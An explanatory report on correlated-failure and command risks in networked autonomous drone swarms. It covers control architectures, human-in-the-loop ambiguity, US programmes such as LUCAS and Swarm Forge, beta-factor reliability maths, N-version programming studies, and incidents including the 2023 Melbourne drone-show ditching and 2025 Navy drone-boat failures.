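# Correlated Failure and Command Risks in Networked Autonomous Weapon Swarms

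## What a networked weapon swarm is and who commands it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that adjust their behaviour to one another while working on a shared task. The vehicles can fly, sail, drive or travel underwater, and they can carry cameras, decoys or explosives. Armed forces want swarms because one person can direct many cheap vehicles at once, and because a coordinated group can search a wide area or overwhelm an air defence in ways the same vehicles could not if they acted separately. As of December 2026, most swarms are still in trials, though Ukraine has used small ones in combat.

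Vehicles that work together must share something, such as software, sensor data, a radio network or a person giving orders. A fault, an enemy's deception or a mistaken order can spread through any of these to every vehicle that depends on it. The result can be correlated failure, in which several vehicles fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The concern is greatest for a centrally networked swarm, which depends on a single controller, data link, software system or shared map of the battlefield to coordinate.

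An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many swarms carry no weapons, and in others a person approves each attack, so a swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. A single missile that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon but not a swarm.

### Swarm, mass and salvo

The word "swarm" has no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute UNIDIR, proposed a working definition: robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, put more weight on adaptation, arguing that a large group of robots is a swarm only if its members coordinate and adapt their movements to form a coherent whole.

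By either definition, most of the drones in the Ukraine war do not fly in swarms. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in one year, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, but its units generally operate them one at a time. Thirty pilots can still attack the same column of vehicles together, but the pilots, rather than the drones, coordinate the attack by talking to each other.

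In a pre-programmed salvo, by contrast, each vehicle follows a route that planners loaded before launch. Drone light shows work this way, so the largest drone counts in the literature can mislead. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that an external computer commanded all of them and that they had no decision-making autonomy. Some light-show drones do sense their neighbours in a limited way to avoid collisions, so the boundary between a salvo and a swarm is slightly blurred.

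The same distinction applies to weapons. The United States first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136, against Iranian targets at the start of the war that began on 28 February 2026. Newdick (2026) writes in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that American forces fired a large number of them. The number was probably smaller than this suggests, because the military had initially produced only dozens, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*. In May 2026 Newdick still treated coordinated LUCAS swarms as an ambition that went beyond launching many drones at once.

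A swarm differs from a pre-programmed salvo in how it responds when the enemy shoots one vehicle down. In a salvo, the others fly on and the lost vehicle's target goes unattacked, unless the planners assigned a spare. In a swarm, the remaining vehicles can take over its task. An observer usually cannot test for this difference. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that without knowing the algorithms it is hard to distinguish a swarm from a large group of robots that do not cooperate, and a video of drones in formation is weak evidence either way. Experts also disagree on the minimum size of a swarm, with some accepting two vehicles and others wanting at least 40.

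The weapons in a salvo share software and a plan, so a programming error can make them all fail. A swarm's weapons also exchange information after launch, which lets the group recover from losses but can spread bad information.

### Command, control and communications

Military doctrine distinguishes command from control. Command is an individual's authority to direct armed forces. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate units, including the responsibility for carrying out orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe command as the "what" and control as the "how". The commander decides, subordinates organise and carry out the decision, and they report the outcome so that the commander can decide again. Many forces add communications as a third element because orders and reports have to be transmitted.

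Engineers who build swarms usually use "command" to mean whatever a person tells the swarm to do, and "control" to mean the algorithms that carry it out. Nobody can steer fifty vehicles by hand, so software handles spacing, routes, the division of tasks and sometimes the identification of targets. Human commanders still decide whether to launch, against what and under which restrictions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that after launch the swarm arguably exercises tactical control over its own members, meaning that it directs their local movements in detail, as a junior leader would in a human unit.

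A person can give the swarm a concrete task, such as going to an area, looking for red objects and forming a boundary around them, if programmers have already defined "red object" and "boundary". The person can also choose from a library of behaviours installed on each vehicle. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the vehicles' software instead recommended actions, and a supervisor approved them, rejected them or sent the group to collect more data.

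An instruction can also be only a limit on where and when a swarm may fly. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 small drones released from military aircraft, planners at first requested a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their routes in the air. The planners had to learn to approve a box of airspace instead. A commander who gives this kind of order knows where the group may go, but not what any one drone will do there.

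### Four ways to arrange control

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) sorted swarms into four models, from most to least centralised. The article followed *The Coming Swarm*, a longer report on military swarms that the think tank CNAS (2014) had published the previous October.

Under centralised control, every vehicle sends its information to one planner, which gives each vehicle its task. Air traffic control works in roughly this way. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a version in which the planner is itself a robot in the group. They think that if a human operator did the planning, the group would arguably no longer be a swarm. A central planner can reach a good plan quickly and is comparatively predictable. However, it needs a lot of bandwidth and is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops the whole system. Designers can reduce this risk by having another vehicle take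 over, but only a vehicle with the right equipment can replace the planner.

A hierarchy puts several "squad leaders" between the person and the rest of the swarm. Each leader directs its own small group and may answer to a higher-level controller. A break in communications does less damage because a squad can keep working under its own leader. However, instructions take longer to arrive as the swarm grows, because each one passes through more intermediaries. An expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the arrangement worked best in small groups.

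Members can also agree among themselves by voting or holding an auction. In an auction, the software on each vehicle bids for a task, based for instance on the vehicle's distance and payload, and the vehicle with the best bid takes the task. This can work over low-bandwidth links, but reaching agreement may take several rounds, and that delay could matter in a fast attack.

In the fourth model, emergent coordination, each vehicle follows local rules about how to react to its neighbours, and the group's behaviour arises from these reactions, as in a flock of starlings. There is no planner or vote. Vehicles that coordinate by watching one another need no radio messages, so Scharre considers them immune to direct jamming of their communications (drowning out a radio signal). The drawback is that the group's behaviour is very hard to predict, even for the engineers who built the vehicles and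 know exactly what each one can do.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate the question of who receives an order from the question of how the swarm's members divide the work. Diagrams that contrast "centralised" and "decentralised" swarms tend to obscure this distinction. A person can send an order to one controller, to several leaders or to the whole group at once. The members can then follow a leader, vote, use a formula to compare the benefits and drawbacks of each option, or react to their neighbours. One swarm can combine these methods, for example by voting on how to share data and following a leader on its route. A swarm whose members vote on tasks can therefore still depend entirely on one operator and one link for its orders.

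No arrangement does well on every measure. The UNIDIR study compared them on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's ability to intervene, and found that the more resilient designs tended to be harder to predict and harder to influence once under way. The comparison is informed judgement, based on a literature review, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts in late 2019. Nobody had tested the designs against each other in flight.

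Dispersed control still has a clear appeal. Scharre argued that a swarm with no central controller to attack "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although an enemy could capture parts of it. That argument covers the loss of a controller but not a defect in software that every member carries.

### One order, from commander to strike

Tracing an order through a swarm is the easiest way to find the parts its drones share. In this simplified, invented example, a commander wants a dozen armed drones to find and destroy missile launchers in a defined area. Real systems differ in the details.

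1. The commander's staff choose the type of target, the area, the time limits and the restrictions, using intelligence that analysts have gathered. Every drone inherits this order, along with any mistake in the intelligence.
2. An operator enters the order at a control station, and software turns it into tasks that a machine can execute. All twelve drones share the operator, the station and the translation.
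3. The tasks travel to the group by radio or satellite. The drones share that link and any relays on the way. Inside the group, messages may pass over a mesh network, in which each member relays messages for the others, as some Russian attack drones now do.
4. Planning software divides the work. Under centralised control the drones share one planner. Under distributed control each drone runs its own copy, usually of the same program.
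5. Each drone works out its position. Small drones typically use satellite navigation for this, so all twelve depend on the same outside signals.
6. Sensors feed recognition software, which labels what they detect. The drones may pool the results into a common picture, the shared estimate of where friends, enemies and civilians are. They share both the picture and the recognition software.
7. If the rules require a person's approval, a request goes back to the operator over the link, and the answer returns the same way. Every request ends up with the same person or small team.
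8. One drone attacks. Its last report, or another drone's view of the result, updates the common picture, and the planning software reassigns the others.

Each drone has little of its own beyond its battery, motor, explosive charge and view of the ground, and even the hardware probably came from the same production line. Replacing the central planner in step 4 with a vote among the drones would still leave them sharing the same order, operator, navigation signals and recognition software.

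Some errors arise before any machine is involved. Military decisions pass through many people, and each narrows the choices of the next. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a targeteer, a staff specialist who develops and nominates targets. The targeteer shapes the list the commander sees by putting one target forward and passing over others. A swarm then transmits the resulting decision, including any error in it, to many vehicles at once.

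### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish three roles a person can have in an attack. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves each attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon can proceed alone but the person can stop it. A person is out of the loop if he or she can neither approve the attack nor stop it in time. These labels concern the decision to attack, so a drone can navigate entirely by itself with a person still in the loop for the strike.

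The words "in time" matter in that last definition, because an operator with a stop button is on the loop only while the link works and there is enough time to notice a mistake and press the button. If the link fails, or if ten drones attack within the same few seconds, the operator may be out of the loop in practice, even if the manual describes them as on it.

Statements by Shield AI, the American company that is putting its Hivemind software on LUCAS, show how ambiguous the labels can be. Its announcement (Shield AI, 2026) promised that humans would remain in control of strike decisions, but also described software that lets vehicles "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". These statements are compatible if the second covers only navigation and coordination, or if the person makes the decision early. The company's president, Brandon Tseng, told Newdick that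 a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force. He compared that decision to launching a cruise missile and said the AI then helps to ensure that the decision "gets fulfilled".

The comparison is reasonable for a fixed target that a person has already identified. It is much less comforting if the person approves an area and a type of target and the software later picks the individual vehicle, because that would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The company's public statements do not make clear which it means. The communications link adds to the doubt. LUCAS flies beyond the operator's line of sight, and Newdick points out that keeping a human in the loop at such distances would be impossible without satellite communications. Yet one advertised benefit of the software is that missions can continue when the enemy cuts the link. A swarm can keep a human in the loop and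 also continue its mission without the link only if the person gives approval before the link goes down, or if the drones hold their fire afterwards.

US policy on lethal autonomous weapons can be read in more than one way. Newdick writes that the US military for now demands an operator in or on the loop for potentially deadly actions. Defense One more carefully notes that the policy itself refers to subordinating these weapons to human judgement. A commander could exercise that judgement when choosing the weapon, place and time, without approving each attack.

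Scharre suggested dividing the human's work among several controllers, so that one watches the health of the vehicles, another sets the goals and a third approves the use of force. This reduces each controller's workload, but a diagram with a single "human" box then shows little about who can stop what.

### Programmes as of December 2026

The largest groups of coordinated robots have carried no weapons. Harvard researchers coordinated about 1,000 simple robots in 2014, and 103 small Perdix drones flew in a surveillance test in 2016. Published trials with weapons, or with drones built to carry them, have mostly involved a handful of vehicles. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that military swarms were not operational. Swarms have since been used in combat, but only on a small scale.

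The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the local company Swarmer in combat, typically with three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. People choose the target, and the software lets the drones settle which of them strikes and when. The drones share the software, the link between them, and the team that launches them. Swarmer said the software had been used in combat more than 100 times and tested with groups of up to 25 drones.

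The Pentagon is trying to build a software layer above individual drones. Its Defense Innovation Unit offered vendors up to $100 million in the Orchestrator prize, run with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for a system that lets a commander task a mixed fleet from different manufacturers in plain language instead of through menus. Defense One contrasts this with two earlier Navy efforts, one with about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another with choreographed flights. Orchestrator would centralise tasking, with one system interpreting the order for every make of vehicle in the fleet, so a misreading would affect all of them. The prize announcement describes this goal but does not demonstrate it on any vehicles.

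Swarm Forge, run by the Pentagon's digital and AI office, is closer to a field trial. Officials planned a test event for 22 to 26 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* describes their solicitation, which called for at least four drones, from more than one vendor, that could operate at once and complete an entire mission, such as finding and striking a target. The officials wanted decentralised control and minimal operator intervention, under what they called "meaningful human command". They presumably set the minimum as low as four because getting drones from competing companies to cooperate is harder than adding copies of one model. In the solicitation, they also conceded that the United States lacked the inventory and doctrine for massed, coordinated robots.

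The military had already held a live demonstration on 8 January 2026, when a drone blew up an inflatable tank during a swarm exercise at Camp Blanding in Florida. This was apparently the exercise that officials called the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil. It shows that the components can work together, but it is weak evidence of how a swarm would perform on a battlefield with jamming, civilians and a moving opponent.

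Putting Shield AI's Hivemind software on LUCAS drones is the most prominent attempt to turn an existing mass-produced weapon into a swarm. Each drone costs about $35,000. Under the plan, the drones share one operator, run the same AI pilot, and can communicate through a few drones that carry satellite terminals. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reported plans to demonstrate a swarm of ten or more drones in autumn 2026. The Pentagon office in charge did not answer questions from Breaking Defense (2026) about its timetable or about other companies taking part. Without published results, it remains unclear whether the demonstration has taken place.

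Tseng's performance figures need similar care. He told Newdick that Shield AI had been shipping hundreds of AI pilots to Ukraine for one-way attack drones, and that the company was now seeing ten out of ten drones hit their targets, up from one in ten. He did not give the number of flights, the type of target or the level of jamming. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about swarming, because a drone that steers itself better on the final approach will hit more often without help from other drones.

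Hivemind has flown on quite different aircraft. In August 2026, Shield AI and Taiwan's state weapons developer, NCSIST, announced a cooperative search with three Taiwanese Mighty Hornet III drones (Liao, 2026, *NCSIST and Shield AI complete autonomous drone mission*). Shield AI says that on 26 October Hivemind flew a formation of several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force's uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) adds that an F-22 pilot had directed one of them some weeks earlier. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), the formation flight was the first of its kind and included tactics for air combat beyond visual range.

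Shield AI says it has integrated its AI pilots on 28 platforms. How much code these versions share is not public. If they share a lot, a single defect could affect several fleets that never fly together, even fleets from different countries.

The Chinese demonstrations in the UNIDIR study are too old to be a good guide to what China's forces can do now. In 2017, a private company flew 1,108 drones in a light show and claimed that drones could land themselves if they fell out of sync. In May 2018, state media showed 56 uncrewed boats avoiding obstacles and forming shapes. A year later, the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan claimed that its armed helicopter drones could carry out coordinated strikes. The boats are the best evidence of coordination among the three, but viewers cannot tell from video whether the boats were adjusting to one another or following directions from a computer on shore.

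The United States also plans to bring its military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. A nominee for commander is due to reach the president by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026). Each armed service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

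The mission statement that Vincent quotes is mostly about working with industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly, rather than flying every American drone from a single control room, as the name could suggest. Shared failure is therefore more likely to come from procurement, because a headquarters that buys for everyone may well buy the same software for everyone. It is still undecided how much authority the headquarters will have. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If legislation does not come, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate his existing powers.

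## Why many drones can fail at once

A military that buys the same software for every drone gives up some of the safety of large numbers. Large numbers help when faults are independent, meaning that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In a swarm of 100, a cracked propeller brings down one drone and the other 99 keep flying. If each drone has a 5% chance of failing during a mission, a commander who needs about 100 working drones can launch 110 and usually have enough.

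Spare drones do not help against a fault they share with the rest of the swarm. An order with the wrong coordinates, a bug in a software update or a wind too strong for the motors affects all 110 drones. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event or defect disables several units that seemed separate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's grid power and sent a tsunami over its flood walls, and the water knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Having 13 generators protected the plant well if one failed to start, but gave much less protection against a flood because most of them stood on low ground.

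### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put numbers on this. Let Q be the total probability that a unit fails during a mission. The beta-factor model splits it in two:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here (1 − β)Q is the probability of a fault that affects only one unit, and βQ is the probability of a cause that affects every unit in the group at once. The fraction β ranges from 0, where all faults are independent, to 1, where the units always fail together.

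In a swarm of 100 drones with Q = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the shared part of the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 drones fail together on one mission in 200. On the other 199, each drone fails independently with a probability of 0.045, and the swarm loses 4.5 drones on average. The average over all missions is 0.005 × 100 + 0.995 × 4.5, or just under 5, which is almost the same as it would be if no faults were shared.

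The spread changes far more. With independent faults, the standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2 drones. With the shared cause, variation among normal missions adds about 4.3 to the variance, and the gap between a normal mission and a total loss adds 0.005 × 0.995 × 95.5², or about 45.4. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum, or about 7 drones.

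| 100 drones, Q = 0.05 | All faults independent (β = 0) | Some faults shared (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses | 5 | about 5 |
| Standard deviation | about 2.2 | about 7 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | effectively zero (about 1 in 10¹³⁰) | about 0.5% |

Extra drones barely reduce the chance of total loss. With the same Q and β, that chance is 0.51% for a group of three and 0.50% for a group of 100.

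The beta factor model is crude. It counts only single failures and failures of the whole group, according to the handbook for risk analysts from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC's own risk models use a more detailed method, which estimates separately how often two, three or more units fail together. Analysts can calculate those figures from records of past failures. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where such records are scarce, as they are for a new weapon.

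The β of 0.1 is only an illustration. If β were 0.01, total loss would occur once in 2,000 missions, and if it were 0.3, about once in 67. Trials would do little to settle which value is right. In the worked example, 50 test missions would have a 78% chance of never encountering the shared fault, and their average losses would probably be slightly lower than the true average. A β measured in peacetime may also be too low for war, when an enemy is looking for weaknesses that all the drones share.

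### Separately written programs can share mistakes

One remedy is to give the drones different software so that a single bug cannot affect all of them, but this helps only to the extent that the programs' errors differ. Engineers had already encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely be wrong on the same input.

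The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a small anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

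Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Some parts of the problem seem to have led different programmers to make the same errors. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities contained the shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to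 blame either, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

The experiment covered a single problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described their work inaccurately. More testing would not necessarily show whether the versions in a given system fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish such independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

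*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) replicated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Agents from five systems, running 23 models, wrote programs from the 1986 specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. These failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical error, which appeared across languages and suppliers.

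Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. These averages overstate the benefit a little, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and the other two members of a trio could outvote it. Voting corrects an error made by one program but not an error shared by two, and the worst trios failed 419 times, roughly as often as many of the faulty programs did alone.

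Each drone in a mixed fleet would normally act on its own program's answer rather than vote with the others. Mixing the software would then limit how many drones an unusual bug could affect, but a mistake that most programmers make would still affect most of the fleet. Using a second supplier also does not prove that failures will be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This is a reason to measure how often two suppliers' target-recognition products fail together, but it does not provide an estimate of that rate because language models are a different kind of software.

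### The Melbourne drone show

A mass loss needs neither a software bug nor an enemy. On the evening of 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 light-show drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The official investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, put the cause down to wind. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft.)

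The manufacturer's wind limit for this model was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground, and the pilot in command knew that the wind higher up was likely to be stronger. The wind passed the limit within seconds of take-off and reached 18.5 metres per second as the drones moved out over the harbour. All 500 drones had the same motors, flew in much the same wind and depended on the same decision to launch.

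The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position about a minute and a half after starting the launch. Every drone that was still connected received the order, but their motors were too weak to hold position against the wind, and most of them sank towards the water. Starting about 40 seconds later, the control station lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

Some of the losses came from collisions between drones, which flew as little as 1.5 metres apart without collision sensors. Several dropped from the upper layers into those below. So a shared cause started the accident, and a chain reaction made it worse. Commanding the whole swarm to return home would probably have caused more collisions, so operators preferred to use that command on single drones or small groups. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure disables every unit, which is too simple for this accident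 because 73 drones stayed out of the water.

The ATSB ruled out an attack. The drones' positions on the control station's screen matched security-camera footage, and they would not have matched if someone had fed the drones false satellite signals. Every command investigators found came from the crew or the drones' own software.

The show was a pre-programmed salvo rather than a swarm, so the accident provides little evidence about coordination software. It is much better evidence about shared decisions, because the crew had several chances to stop. The control software displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and neither pilot knew about the display. The operator's wind plan suggested sending up a single drone first to test the air, but nobody did, and the step was not on any checklist. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new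 chief executive were waiting for the show.

In a later, smaller incident, 89 drones were lost at a show over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation, but its initial notice gave no cause.

### Normal accidents and the time to correct them

Wind is easy to understand once someone has looked at the right number, but Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* covers failures that are much harder to foresee. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

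His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the cooling pumps. The backup cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light showing that it was closed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All of this took 13 seconds, and the operators needed more than two hours to find the stuck valve. Each fault was minor and preventable, and none of them alone explains the accident.

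An armed swarm would probably have both of Perrow's properties. Its drones would react to each other, the terrain and an enemy in more combinations than anyone can test, and faster than a person can follow. However, Perrow's theory gives no accident rate. Scharre, who applies it to weapons, accepts that engineers often cannot predict the rate, and "inevitable over a long enough time" could mean an accident every month or one every century.

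Scharre argues that the damage a faulty weapon can do depends on its inherent hazard, meaning what it carries and where it operates, and on how much time passes before a person can correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both were prone to mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones, Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target, and the operator might not be able to call it back. An unsupervised, reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

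That damage comes from one weapon, but a software flaw in one is likely to exist in every copy, so Scharre says militaries must add up the potential damage from all weapons of the type that are operating at the same time. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Human soldiers make many mistakes too, but he says thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer errors than people on average and still carry a greater risk of catastrophe. Similarly, the average in the beta-factor example hardly changed, but total loss became a real possibility.

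Scharre's argument rests on reasoning and analogy, since he had no case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons to cite. He does cite a near miss involving a shared flaw, in which eight American F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The pilots survived. The contrast with soldiers is also weaker than it first looks, because a false intelligence report or a bad order can mislead thousands of people at once. Some of those people may notice the problem and refuse, though that takes time.

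### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers reject the idea that such accidents are unavoidable. They study high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous and complicated technology with very few accidents. Examples include the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, these organisations learn from small failures, defer to whoever knows the most about the problem, and let authority move between the centre and the front line as the situation demands. Some scholars have proposed these organisations as a model for handling autonomous weapons.

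This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, and the Melbourne case partly supports it. After the loss, the operator required two approved pilots at every show, single-drone test flights, and several set points where the crew must decide whether to continue. Any of these measures might well have prevented the loss.

Experienced crews keep aircraft carriers safe partly because they can depart from a procedure when they see something going wrong, but a swarm in the air may leave no time for that. In 2003, operators did regain control of American Patriot air-defence batteries after two friendly shootdowns, before the errors could multiply. Crews would also have few small failures to learn from if a swarm failed only once in 200 missions but lost every drone when it did.

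*Machine Failing* argues that both schools start too late, when the armed forces already have the weapon. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that it cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, usually long before operators see the software. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system so long without restarting it.

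## Shared software and target recognition

Other Patriot batteries ran the same program as the one at Dhahran, and any of them would have developed the same timing error and lost accuracy if its crew had left it running as long.

A defect can be in the original program or arrive later in an update. It can also be in the configuration settings that adapt the program to a particular mission or vehicle, or in a trained model, the set of numbers that a recognition system has learned from example images. Changing a setting or a model can alter what every vehicle does, even though it may look less serious than changing the code.

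Identical copies of software fail together only when they meet the same trigger. If crews had restarted their Patriot batteries at different times, the batteries would not all have lost accuracy at once. Such differences protect a swarm less, because its members start up together, operate in the same place and often receive the same orders. The eight F-22s whose computers failed at the date line were all crossing it on the same deployment.

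### Bugs, safety rules and misread scenes

A coding fault makes a program do something its designers did not intend, as the Patriot's timing error did. Once engineers find the fault, they can usually correct every copy with one patch.

A safety rule can stop a whole fleet even when it works as designed. Suppose each boat cuts its engine when an instruction fails a validity check. That is sensible if one boat receives a garbled message, but if the control station mistakenly sends the same badly formatted instruction to 30 boats, all 30 stop. Deleting the rule would leave the boats acting on bad instructions.

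A recognition model can fail without either kind of fault, because no line of its code defines what a tank looks like. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its labels match the ones people gave to the example images. If a scene differs from those examples, the model still produces a label, often with high confidence, and may give no error message.

Defense One reported in December 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time on images unlike those it had learned from, although its confidence scores implied 90%. It had learned from images of a single missile at an oblique angle, then was given images from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly above. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 25% figure does not indicate current accuracy. The gap between accuracy and confidence matters more, because an operator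 who relies on the confidence score would have no reason to doubt the label.

### The May 2025 boat exercise

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise when boats running a program called Lattice rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Lattice comes from the American defence company Anduril and lets people direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. The idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and military personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported this in the Wall Street Journal on 27 November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

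The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats. More than a dozen boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which draws on the same Wall Street Journal investigation. Anduril says "several" boats had to be towed and does not name the exercise, though it is very probably the same one. The simplest reading is that at least 13 of the 30 boats, or 43%, stopped.

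The public accounts do not make clear how many of the 30 boats were running Lattice, so the 43% figure is not a failure rate for Lattice. The Navy had a second supplier of autonomy software, L3Harris. A June test in which an operator accidentally activated a towed boat included boats running both suppliers' software, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). If the May fleet was also mixed, the share of Lattice boats that failed could have been much higher than 43%.

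Four sailors criticised Anduril in a routine follow-up report, where such criticism is unusual. They warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances". They also saw "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

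Nobody has published a technical explanation. The sailors' wording suggests the configuration was at fault. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault and said it was fixed before testing resumed. The automatic idling looks like a safety rule that turned a mistake elsewhere into a mass stop, but the boats may instead have wrongly rejected valid inputs.

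Anduril defended its testing as a whole, saying that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. It said the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. A spokesperson called test failures "natural – and intentional" in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Chief executive Brian Schimpf blamed established contractors for the bad publicity, telling Albergotti (2025) in *Anduril CEO* that they would "fight dirty".

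Anduril has a point, since it is much better to discover a fault that stops boats in an exercise than in a war. But the share of tests that fail is a poor measure of this risk. A company could run a thousand successful tests on single vehicles and learn nothing about a mistake that stops a dozen at once. When that mistake appeared, it would add only one failure to the total. A good overall record also doesn't show that anyone vetted this configuration, which is what the sailors wanted.

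### The July 2025 collision

Two months later, a boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second uncrewed boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, Jeans reported for Reuters in August 2025. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the boats. A video of the collision shows the moving boat approach at high speed, ride up on a wave and appear to continue on its course after the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025).

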